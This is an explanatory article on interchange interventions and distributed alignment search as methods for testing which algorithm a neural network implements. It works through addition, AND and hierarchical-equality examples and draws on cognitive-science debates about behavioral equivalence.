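# Interchange interventions: telling apart algorithms that behave the same in neural networks

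## Why behavior leaves the algorithm open, and the swap test

An interchange intervention is an experiment to find out how a neural network gets its answers. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) with the values they take on a different input, and observes the output. A proposed algorithm predicts the results of these altered runs as well as normal ones, and algorithms that agree on every normal run can predict different outputs for the altered runs. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and their collaborators developed the method from 2020 onward. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks through algorithms a person can follow.

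A network that adds three numbers without error could add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. In exact arithmetic, (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) are equal for every input, so we can't determine from the network's inputs and outputs which order it uses, if either.

### One function, many algorithms

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a machine that processes information. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register, for example, adds because addition fits the way prices combine. The middle level covers representation and algorithm, which are how the register encodes numbers (in decimal or binary, say) and the steps it takes (adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a column passes nine). The lowest level is the physical device. A cash register and a child with a pencil may run the same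 algorithm on very different hardware.

Trained networks are unusual in that their lowest level is fully visible. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, down to the last weight. But those facts give little understanding without Marr's middle level, a description of the algorithm the network uses.

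Two systems are behaviorally equivalent when they give the same output for every input in a stated set. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held models of the mind to a stricter standard, which he called strong equivalence. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller explains that strong equivalence requires every intermediate state of one procedure to have exactly one counterpart in the other. Whenever the first procedure moves from one state to another, the second must move between the counterparts.

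Buller uses the philosopher Owen Flanagan's example of a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the inputs 1 to 5 and then 126 for the input 6. One program that does this computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. Another ends in + (2n − n) instead of + n. Their outputs never differ, but the second program passes through states that the first does not, so they are behaviorally equivalent without being strongly equivalent. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations of the computer. Buller objects that they are incompatible accounts of what goes on inside it. This seems right, since the computer either doubles n and then subtracts n or it doesn't.

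A third program, "return n", also fits the first five observations but fails at 6, where the product stops being zero. A wider set of inputs can settle disagreements of this kind without any experiment on the machine's insides. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* shows how a narrow set can mislead. A box emits single and double electrical spikes, nearly always with the double one first, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", though it looks like a fact about the wiring. It disappears when the box is given French or German.

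So "these two algorithms behave the same" can mean that they agree on the inputs tested so far or that they agree on all inputs. If we know only that they agree on the tested inputs, trying more may reveal a difference, and this is easy to do with a network. But no input can distinguish algorithms that agree on all inputs, like the two ways of adding.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

Psychologists faced this problem long before large neural networks existed. In the 1970s they debated whether a person who pictures a scene holds in mind something like a picture or a set of abstract statements about it. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioral data alone could not settle the question, because each kind of theory can be made to match the other's predictions.

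The proof is short. A model encodes a stimulus as an internal representation (step E), transforms that representation (step T), and decodes the result into a response (step D). Now take a different kind of representation, and suppose that a one-to-one function f translates the first kind into the second, with an inverse that a machine can compute. Give the rival model these steps, reading each product from right to left:

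$$E^* = fE, \qquad T^* = fTf^{-1}, \qquad D^* = Df^{-1}$$

When the rival runs them in order, every f meets its inverse and cancels:

$$D^*T^*E^* = Df^{-1}\,fTf^{-1}\,fE = DTE$$

The rival responds to every stimulus exactly as the original does. It also takes one step for each step of the original, so it can reproduce reaction times if it can complete each translated step in the time the original needs.

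Anderson applied this to a task in which people see a tilted letter and judge whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, a grid of filled and empty cells turns by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright. Anderson's rival theory instead uses a list of statements about line segments, their lengths and their angles, and each step changes the angle terms slightly. Both theories can produce the same judgments, and both predict that people take longer when the tilt is larger.

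Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusion. Hayes-Roth lists five fallacies, one of which is the assumption that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. Anderson had openly stated a condition of this kind, and it excludes some pairs of algorithms, including the two ways of adding three numbers. After one addition, the first algorithm holds x + y and z, and the second holds x and y + z. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both leave the first algorithm holding 3 and 3, but the second holds 1 and 5 for the first input and 2 and 4 for the second. No function turns the first algorithm's state into the second's, so neither is a recoding of the other. The mimicry proof therefore does not apply to them, but behavior still can't show which one is in use, because both give the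 same output for every input.

### Timing and errors

Psychologists usually replied that behavior includes more than the answer. How long people take and how often they make mistakes vary from problem to problem, and a good model should match both patterns. Pylyshyn asks why a calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but takes the same time to add numbers of any size. An explanation has to describe the calculator's method.

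In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Buller recounts, people saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to say whether it was on the list. A search that stops as soon as it finds the digit gives the same answers as one that always runs to the end, but response times can help tell them apart. Response times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on where in the list the digit stood, which suggests a search that runs to the end. Psychologists can still infer different processes from the same data, and *Cognitive Architectures*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, uses Sternberg's experiments as its example of this.

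Buller is more critical of both kinds of evidence. Errors are outputs, so if the system answers 56 when the right answer is 54, any candidate algorithm that reproduces its behavior also answers 56, and the error cannot favor one such candidate over another. Response times do go beyond the input-output function, but an algorithm on paper has no running time. The same algorithm may run faster on one physical system than on another, so response times are evidence about the algorithm only if we make assumptions about how the hardware carries out each step.

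We can learn very little from timing about the steps inside a network of fixed depth, however useful timing is for studying people. Such a network applies the same layers in the same order to every input. For inputs of the same length, it does the same number of multiplications and additions whether the problem is 1 + 1 + 1 or 487 + 962 + 355, so any difference in running time comes from the computer it runs on. A language model that writes out its working takes longer on some questions because it runs the whole network again for each piece of text it produces, but the length of that text is already part of its observable output.

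Anderson's conclusion held "barring decisive physiological data", which Anderson thought possible in principle for brains but unlikely to arrive. In deep learning models, by contrast, researchers can measure and manipulate every component with perfect precision, as Geiger and colleagues stress. The difficulty is deciding which manipulation would count as evidence for which algorithm.

### The swap test

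An algorithm and a network are easier to compare when both are described in the same format. Geiger and colleagues use causal models. A causal model has a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that sets the variable's value from the values of other variables. Input variables don't depend on any other variables, no variables depend on output variables, and the rest are intermediate variables. A network is a causal model with one variable per neuron. The algorithm (x + y) + z is a much smaller causal model, with three inputs, one intermediate variable holding x + y, and one output. A candidate algorithm is an algorithm written as a causal model and proposed as an account of a network.

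An intervention fixes some of the variables at chosen values, in place of whatever their mechanisms would have produced, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. An interchange intervention, or swap for short, is an intervention in which the chosen values come from another run of the same model. The base input is the one the model is processing. The source input is the one that supplies the values. The recipe has three steps:

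1. Run the model on the source input and record the values of the chosen variables.
2. Start the model on the base input, but hold those variables at the recorded values.
3. Let everything downstream run, and read the output.

A swap can also draw on several sources at once, with a different group of variables taking its values from each.

Many researchers call this operation on a network "activation patching", and Geiger and colleagues treat the two as the same. Mostly, only the use varies. A patching study may measure only how much the output changes, which shows where in the network something important happens. A test of an algorithm also needs a prediction of what the output should become. A swap inserts only activations that the network produces on some input, whereas other interventions insert zeros or noise. This matters when comparing the network with an algorithm, because a value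 that no input produces may not correspond to anything in the algorithm.

The comparison also needs an alignment, which pairs each intermediate variable of the algorithm with a part of the network said to carry it. The parts must not overlap, and some neurons may belong to no variable. The alignment must also map activations to values. In practice, the researcher runs the network normally and takes the activations in a part on each input to stand for the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input. If two inputs produce identical activations in the part but different values of the variable, the alignment is inconsistent and the candidate algorithm fails under it.

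With an alignment in hand, the researcher makes the same swap twice, once in the algorithm and once in the paired part of the network, and compares the outputs. Write A(b, s) for the algorithm's output after a swap with base b and source s, and N(b, s) for the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which they match:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s)\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{N(b,s) = A(b,s)\}\big]$$

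The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and P is the distribution the researcher draws input pairs from. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, the rate at which the network's answers match the algorithm's. Any information IIA adds to accuracy therefore comes from pairs of different inputs. Three one-digit numbers give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs.

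IIA measures how close a candidate algorithm comes to being a causal abstraction of a network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction, under a given alignment, when intervening on the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The full definition requires agreement on every variable of the algorithm, while IIA compares only outputs. In a blog post on the method, the Stanford AI Lab reports models with perfect accuracy on their task but imperfect IIA, because they had found good solutions other than the one being tested.

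### Adding three numbers

The post's example is a network that adds three numbers, in which one hidden neuron may carry x + y. The base input is (1, 3, 5) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the swap replaces the base's x + y, which is 4, with the source's, which is 9, so the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. If the network also returns 14 after the matching swap on the hidden neuron, that is some evidence for the alignment. Neither input sums to 14, so the network would be unlikely to produce that output by accident.

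The rival hypothesis is that the neuron carries y + z. The two algorithms give the same output on every input, but the swap can produce a different output under each. Let the base be (1, 2, 3), whose total is 6, and the source (4, 5, 9), whose total is 18. If the neuron carries x + y, the swap brings in 4 + 5 = 9, the base still supplies z = 3, and the output is 12. If it carries y + z, the swap brings in 5 + 9 = 14, the base supplies x = 1, and the output is 15.

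Changing a single digit can remove the disagreement. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, a neuron carrying x + y gives 9 + 3 = 12, and one carrying y + z gives 1 + 11 = 12. The network may well return 12, but then the experimenter learns nothing about which grouping it uses.

If the source's numbers are x′, y′, z′, then swapping x + y gives x′ + y′ + z, and swapping y + z gives x + y′ + z′. The two results are equal exactly when x′ − x = z′ − z, as in the useless pair, where both x and z go up by 3.

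A pair that separates these two hypotheses may not separate others. The table gives the output after a swap into the base (1, 2, 3), depending on what the swapped part carries.

| What the part carries | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| y + z | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| z alone | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| the whole total | 18 | 15 | 13 |
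| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The source (4, 5, 9) distinguishes a part that carries x + y from one that carries y + z, but it gives 12 both for a part that carries x + y and for one that carries only z. The source (4, 5, 6) separates those last two, though it can't distinguish x + y from y + z. The source (2, 4, 7) can distinguish all of them because it raises the three numbers in the base input (1, 2, 3) by 1, 2 and 4, so each possible combination of inputs shifts the total by a different amount.

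This affects how to read an IIA score. Suppose a neuron carries x + y, and someone tests the hypothesis that it carries y + z, drawing base and source inputs at random. If the numbers range from 0 to 9, the wrong hypothesis matches the network on 6.7% of swaps, which is low enough to reject it. If each number is only 0 or 1, it matches on 37.5%. Tasks with a yes-or-no output have the same problem, because a wrong hypothesis will often predict the network's output by chance when only two outputs are possible. Researchers can avoid this by working out what each candidate predicts before testing the network, then choosing base and source pairs on which the predictions differ.

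Even with good pairs, both candidates can pass. Suppose a network keeps x, y and z in three separate neurons and adds them all in one step. Swapping the x and y neurons together, with (4, 5, 9) as the source, gives 12, as (x + y) + z predicts. Swapping the y and z neurons together gives 15, as x + (y + z) predicts. Both candidates pass on every pair, each under its own alignment, although the network never forms either partial sum. We can only test an algorithm together with an alignment, much as Anderson held that one can only test a representation together with the processes that operate on it. It therefore matters how much freedom the alignment has. Some methods apply a learned rotation to a layer's activations before swapping, and if any invertible function may replace the rotation, the test can end up accepting almost any algorithm.

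### Probes show presence, swaps show use

An older way to look for an intermediate variable is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can predict x + y from a layer, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it.

Suppose one hidden neuron holds x + y exactly, but its outgoing weight is zero, and the answer reaches the output by a different route. A probe on that neuron scores 100%, but swapping in the neuron's value from any source leaves the output for base (1, 2, 3) at 6 (last row of the table).

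A probe can also do part of the computation itself. In the earlier example, where a layer holds x, y and z in separate neurons, a probe can compute x + y by adding two of them. It can just as easily compute x − y, which has no bearing on the total. If we change the first two neurons from 1 and 2 to 3 and 0, the difference goes from −1 to 3, but the sum stays at 3 and the network still outputs 6.

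Probes are still useful for deciding where to swap. A large model has an enormous number of possible alignments, and the Stanford AI Lab post describes using probes to find likely locations for a variable. It also describes using attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the output, to help rule out parts that contribute nothing.

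## An AND network whose variables are spread over two neurons

A swap can fail even when the network runs the candidate algorithm, because the researcher swapped the wrong part of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are true.

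The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂ (1 for true, 0 for false), two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The answer is true if o is above zero and false otherwise. Most networks apply a nonlinear function at each layer, but this one doesn't, so its hidden layer is just the input turned by 20 degrees. With cos 20° ≈ 0.94 and sin 20° ≈ 0.34, the network gets all four inputs right:

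| Input | h₁ | h₂ | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The candidate algorithm has two intermediate variables, V₁ and V₂. V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is V₁ AND V₂. The obvious alignment pairs V₁ with the first hidden neuron and V₂ with the second.

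### The swap that fails

When we swap V₁ with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm and the network give different outputs. In the algorithm, V₁ changes from false to true while V₂ stays true, so the output becomes true. In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false. One mismatch is enough to show that the algorithm is not a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment.

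The swap fails because the first input affects the output through both neurons. It adds 0.94 through h₁ and 0.34 through h₂, but the swap transfers only the 0.94. Adding 0.34 to −0.26 would give 0.08, the value the network computes for (1, 1).

With (1, 0) as the source instead, h₁ becomes 0.94 and the output is 0.08, so the network matches the algorithm, but only because two errors cancel. The first input's 0.34 through h₂ is still missing, and the swap has also removed the −0.34 that the second input had been contributing through h₁. Over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, swapping h₁ matches the algorithm 15 times, an IIA of 94%. Someone who tried only a few random pairs could easily miss the exception.

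The other groups of neurons do worse. Pairing V₁ with h₂ gives 11 matches out of 16, and pairing it with both neurons gives 12. So a researcher who tried every group of neurons and insisted on a perfect score would reject the algorithm.

### Rotating before swapping

Now turn the hidden layer back by 20 degrees and call the new coordinates y₁ and y₂:

$$y_1 = h_1\cos 20^\circ + h_2\sin 20^\circ = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -h_1\sin 20^\circ + h_2\cos 20^\circ = x_2$$

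The base (0, 1) has new coordinates (0, 1), and the source has (1, 1). Replacing only the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1). Turning this forward by 20 degrees gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which counts as true. All 16 swaps of y₁ now match the algorithm's predictions for V₁, and all 16 swaps of y₂ match its predictions for V₂.

Only the alignment has changed, so the earlier failure was a false negative. Geiger and colleagues call the negative conclusion "spurious", since nothing justified looking for the variables along the axes of individual neurons. A failed swap refutes an algorithm only under the alignment tested.

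They call the repaired operation a distributed interchange intervention. It re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts the result back. If h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the network continues from

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(M R\,h_s + (I - M) R\,h_b\big)$$

Here R is the alignment map, and the matrix M keeps the coordinates to be swapped and sets the others to zero. An ordinary swap of neurons is the special case in which R changes nothing. With several sources, each supplies its own block of coordinates, and the base supplies the rest.

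In the 1980s, before these methods existed, Paul Smolensky and other neural network researchers argued for the idea behind it, that a concept can be a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in several concepts.

### Distributed alignment search

A single angle describes every rotation of the AND network's hidden layer, so we could simply try them all. Any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees passes all 16 swaps, which means that a perfect IIA doesn't even determine the exact rotation. A layer with hundreds of neurons has far too many rotations to try. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead finds one by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each reduce a measure of error. The procedure goes as follows:

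1. Train the network on its task, then freeze its weights. Nothing later in the procedure changes them.
2. Write down a candidate algorithm, choose a layer of the network, and decide how many rotated coordinates each intermediate variable will get. These coordinates span the variable's subspace.
3. Build training examples. Each one has a base input, one or more source inputs, a choice of which variables to swap, and a label. To get the label, run the candidate algorithm with the same swap and record its output.
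4. Start from some orthogonal matrix R, which can turn or reflect the activations but can't stretch them. Use it to perform the distributed swap, and let the rest of the frozen network run.
5. Compare the network's output with the label, adjust R to bring them closer, and repeat over many examples.
6. Fix R and measure IIA on base and source pairs that played no part in the training.

The usual measure of error in step 5 is cross-entropy. In the notation for swaps from the previous section, where A(b, s) is the algorithm's output, DAS looks for the R that minimizes

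$$\sum_{(b,s)} -\log p_R\big(A(b,s)\mid b, s\big)$$

where p_R is the probability that the network, after the swap, assigns to the algorithm's answer.

Training the rotation requires many pairs of inputs, as the AND network shows. For the swap that failed, from (1, 1) into (0, 1), the output rises from −0.26 with no rotation to 0.08 at 20 degrees and 0.14 at 30 degrees, so training on that pair alone would make the rotation too large. At 30 degrees, swapping (1, 0) into (1, 1) gives false where the algorithm gives true, so including that pair in the training reduces the angle.

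At 30 degrees, swapping one coordinate also moves the output further than replacing the whole hidden layer would. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found the same excess in language models when they trained DAS with cross-entropy. A later section covers the false positives that learned maps can produce.

For one of their tasks, Geiger and colleagues built 640,000 training examples and 19,200 test examples for each candidate algorithm. Their main tables give IIA on the training pairs, and an appendix plots it for unseen pairs. They trained each rotation from three random starting points and reported the best, because gradient descent can settle on a rotation that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists.

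Because the labels come from the candidate algorithm, DAS searches for the alignment that fits that candidate best. A high score is more informative when DAS has searched just as thoroughly for alignments with rival candidates and they scored lower.

### What the researcher still chooses

DAS learns the rotation, but in its original form the researcher picks the layer, the size of the subspace and the candidate algorithm. A poor choice of any of these can produce another false negative.

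Size was the first of these choices to be learned during training. For a layer of 1,024 numbers, DAS should in principle run once for every size from 1 to 1,024. In practice, people try a few sizes, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) warn in *Interpretability at Scale* that this can miss real structure. Their variant, Boundless DAS, learns the size along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate starts as a blend of its base and source values, and training gradually sharpens the blend until every coordinate comes entirely from one or the other. They still chose by hand which 7 of their model's 32 layers to search, and wrote the four candidate algorithms themselves. *HyperDAS* (2025) uses a second neural network to choose the subspace and the text positions at which to swap, within a layer the researcher has picked.

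Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the approach so far has required the researcher to supply an algorithm that can run. Their method doesn't need one. Since IIA compares only outputs, the researcher instead provides a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the answer. The network's own outputs then serve as the training targets. This makes it easier to locate a single variable, but a test between two algorithms still needs a prediction from each.

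These remaining choices limit what we can conclude from a failed search. Wu and colleagues say that when no alignment is found, it "could easily be a failure of the alignment search ...". *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing claims about how models explain themselves, similarly proposes that a negative result means only "not established", and only for the intervention, place and strength tested.

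*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search for carry variables in two versions of a language model doing four-digit addition. The base and source problems differed in whether a carry entered the tens or hundreds column, and a successful swap would change exactly one digit of the answer. On held-out problems, the best interventions succeeded 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Success rates were also low on the problems used to choose among training runs (3.1% and 9.4%). The models may not store a carry as a separate variable, or they may store it somewhere the search did not cover or in a form that no rotation can isolate. We can't tell which from these results.

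### Searching over groups of neurons

Before DAS, researchers chose groups of neurons, swapped each group and kept the one with the highest IIA. This works when each variable happens to be stored in its own group of neurons. In *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger sets the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons compare one pair of objects and four others compare a second pair. Ordinary swaps of those groups match the algorithm on all 2,048 test examples.

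Training does not guarantee such a layout, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of neurons. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take around 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds. Their brute-force baseline therefore tested only blocks of neighboring neurons, which took 31 seconds for 32 blocks. Even a complete search fails on the AND network, because none of the three possible groups of neurons is right.

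DAS also takes a lot of computation, but for different reasons. A full rotation of 512 numbers has about 260,000 entries to learn, although learning only the directions to be swapped reduces this to about 1,000 for a two-dimensional subspace. Repeating the training for every layer and subspace size often adds more computation than the size of the rotation does.

### PLOT

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), short for progressive localization via optimal transport, changes how the search for a location works. It swaps each variable in the candidate algorithm over a set of input pairs and records how the output changes. It then does the same for each candidate part of the network, which might be a neuron, a block of neurons or a whole layer. The recorded changes give each variable and each part a signature, which is a list of its effects on the output.

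Optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, matches variables to parts with similar signatures. It produces a table of weights, since one variable may match several parts. The method then uses a second set of pairs to choose how many of the best-matching parts to change and how strongly, and a third set to measure the final IIA. It needs no gradient descent and learns no rotation. But because it tunes the strength, the final intervention can change activations by more or less than a true swap would.

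On a small network that compares two pairs of objects, PLOT reached an average IIA of 0.993 in 3.9 seconds. DAS reached 0.997 in 184 seconds, which included trying three layers and 16 subspace sizes for each variable. Chang and colleagues average over two kinds of test pair, those in which the source changes the variable's value and those in which it doesn't. They do this because an intervention that has no effect still passes every test in which the value stays the same. In the AND network, swapping nothing matches the algorithm's prediction for V₁ on 12 of the 16 pairs, including all eight where V₁ keeps its value but only four of the eight where it changes.

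Neurons were a poor choice of parts in a network trained to add two four-bit numbers. PLOT's best IIA for the carries was 0.79 with blocks of neurons and 0.94 with axes along the main directions in which the activations vary. DAS reached 0.99 with learned rotations. A researcher who tried only neurons might have concluded that the network tracks carries poorly.

PLOT can also choose the location and leave the rotation to DAS. On the adder, this combination matched the accuracy of the full DAS search in 15 seconds instead of 55. On multiple-choice questions answered by Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, it reduced the search time from about 510 minutes to 25, while IIA fell from 0.896 to 0.875.

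## Hierarchical equality in a small trained network

The AND network had hand-picked weights, so there was never any doubt about how it worked. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on a network that had learned its weights from examples. Its input is four objects, w, x, y and z, in two pairs. The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does, and false if only one does:

$$(w = x) = (y = z)$$

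So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Researchers call this task hierarchical equality because it requires comparing the results of two comparisons.

### Matching relations

The task goes back to the psychologist David Premack's experiments with chimpanzees. In the standard version, relational match-to-sample, the animal sees a pair such as AA and chooses between BB and CD. The correct choice is BB because its two objects match each other, as the two in AA do, even though the pairs share no objects. *The codes of man and beasts* (Premack, 1983) proposed that an animal could use something like mental images to keep track of where things are, but that judging relations between relations "requires a more abstract code".

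Chimpanzees don't match relations, such as pairing AA with BB, without special training. Premack taught them one plastic "word" for same and another for different, and they then matched pairs correctly from the first problem. According to Premack's essay *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy*, an animal can compare two apples by mentally laying one over the other, but this doesn't work for AA and BB. The essay suggests that the animal could instead label each pair "same" or "different" and then match the labels, or use another approach.

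Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, explain why psychologists took success at matching pairs as a sign of abstract thought. To match single objects, an animal only has to remember what it saw and look for it again, which honeybees and ten-month-old babies learn to do. To match pairs, they argue, it has to store a mental symbol that means "same" or "different", whatever the objects are. The same ability underlies analogy and metaphor. Children under about five usually fail the pair-matching task, and so do most animals, even after tens of thousands of training trials.

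Language doesn't seem to be necessary for judging relations between relations. In *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) found that chimpanzees with no language training, but with experience of tokens that consistently stood for abstract relations, did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with a lot of language training.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, think an animal could succeed without any concept of sameness, by estimating how varied the sample is and picking the choice that is about equally varied. They point to an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the icons matched but fell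 to chance when they differed. An animal that measures variety would show this pattern because, by entropy, a standard measure of variety, 16 different icons score 4 bits and two different icons score only 1, which is much closer to the 0 of a matching display.

So an animal that matches labels and one that matches amounts of variety can both pass the same test. Failure is also hard to interpret, because human adults, who certainly can match relations, did so only about half the time when Kroupin and Carey gave them a modified version.

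### The network

Some researchers doubted that a standard network could learn even simple equality in a way that carried over to new objects. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, attributed the problem to how earlier experiments had encoded the objects. If each object has its own input neuron, the neuron for an object that never appears in training stays at zero, so its outgoing weights don't change and are still untrained when the object appears in the test. Geiger and colleagues instead represented each object as a list of random numbers, so that every object uses every input neuron, and tested the networks only on objects that had not appeared in training.

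Networks did learn hierarchical equality this way, but slowly. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples to reach its best accuracy, and one with a single hidden layer needed nearly 100,000. The researchers also trained a network on simple equality alone and used it three times, once for each pair and once to compare the two results. It beat chance with no training on the full task and was almost perfect within 2,000 examples. Splitting up the task helped, but the researchers had built in the split by hand, and an ordinary network trained on the whole task might not find it.

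For the DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}([w; x; y; z]W_1 + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1W_2 + b_2), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2W_3 + b_3)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a last step turns h₃ into a probability for each answer. If each object is a list of four numbers, the input and every hidden layer have 16 numbers. Another version has 32. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network answered every test example correctly. The test used vectors it had never seen, so it can't have memorized the objects, but the perfect score doesn't tell us which algorithm it learned.

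The network with hand-set weights in Geiger's tutorial shows one way to solve the task with ReLUs. Let p be the total difference between w and x, adding up the gaps between their numbers, and let q be the same for y and z. The first layer computes the pieces of p and q. The second layer computes p, q and the difference between them, and the network answers false when

$$|p - q| - 0.999999\,(p + q) > 0$$

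If only the right pair matches, say with p = 0.8 and q = 0, the left side is just above zero, so the answer is false. If neither pair matches, say with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the left side is about 0.3 − 1.3 = −1.0, so the answer is true. If both match, it is exactly zero, which also counts as true.

### Three algorithms that solve it

Geiger and colleagues tested three candidates on the trained network:

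1. Both equalities: work out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compare the two results.
2. Left equality only: work out whether w = x, then get the answer from that result and the objects y and z.
3. First object: carry w forward as it is, and leave all the comparing to the final step.

All three give the right answer on every input. A swap with (A, A, B, B) as the base and (C, C, D, E) as the source separates the second from the third. If the swapped part of the network carries left equality, the swap replaces "same" with "same", and the answer stays true. If it carries the first object, the swap replaces the first A with C, so the left pair no longer matches and the answer becomes false.

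We can't use this source to distinguish a part that carries left equality from one that has no effect, because the output stays true in both cases. We can learn little from any single swap when the output is only true or false. The table gives the predictions for three sources, all with (A, A, B, B) as the base.

| What the part carries | Source (C, C, D, E) | Source (C, D, E, E) | Source (C, D, E, F) |
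|---|---|---|---|
| left equality | true | false | false |
| right equality | false | true | false |
| the first object | false | false | false |
| the final answer | false | false | true |
| nothing that affects the output | true | true | true |

No two rows are the same, so three swaps are enough to tell these five possibilities apart.

The first candidate has two variables, and swapping both from the same source would be a weak test because the algorithm would return the source's answer, as the network would if we swapped the entire layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore took the two equalities from different sources whenever they swapped both. For example, suppose the base is (A, B, C, C), left equality comes from (D, D, E, F), and right equality comes from (G, H, I, I). The answer to all three inputs is false, but the swap combines "same" on the left with "same" on the right, so the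 algorithm predicts true. The network can't match that prediction by repeating its answer to any of the three inputs.

### Results by layer

DAS searched each hidden layer for each candidate. The ranges below cover six settings, which combine two network sizes with three subspace sizes.

| Candidate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both equalities | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
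| left equality only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |

Chance is 0.5 because half of the correct labels were true and half were false. DAS therefore found parts of the first layer that behave like the two equalities, but nothing there that behaves like the first object. The first candidate scored 0.88 even with a single coordinate for each equality.

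These scores are the best of three runs on the training pairs. Memorization is unlikely to explain them, because a rotation of 16 numbers has only 120 adjustable angles to fit 640,000 pairs.

A brute-force search over groups of neurons did much worse. The best block of neighboring neurons in layer 1 reached 0.60 for both equalities, but this figure may be wrong. The paper reports the same nine brute-force scores for a different task with a language model, so one set is presumably a copying error. Geiger and colleagues also converted the learned rotation into the nearest alignment that uses whole neurons. This reached 0.73, which isn't affected by the duplication and is still far below 1.00.

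The scores may fall after the first layer because the later layers still contain information about the pairs, but in a form that no swap can isolate. In Geiger's hand-built network, the second layer has one neuron for p, one for q, and others for the difference between them. With (A, A, B, B) as the base, all of these neurons are zero. Swapping in only the p neuron from a source with p = 0.8 leaves the stored difference at zero. The network's score is then about 0 − 0.8, which means true, though the algorithm predicts false.

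By the third layer, the trained network may contain little except its answer. If so, swaps there could produce only the base's answer or the source's. The prediction for left equality matches the base's answer when the two left pairs have the same relation, and the source's answer when the two right pairs do. Each happens half the time, so the score would be about 0.5 either way, as DAS found.

### Coarser algorithms and rival algorithms

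The first two candidates have close scores, and both can be true. If we delete the variable for right equality from the first algorithm and let the final step compare y and z directly, we get the second algorithm. Geiger calls this step marginalizing in the lecture slides *Tree-Structured Algorithms as Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The slides also show how to simplify a causal model by merging several variables into one or by changing the values that a variable can take.

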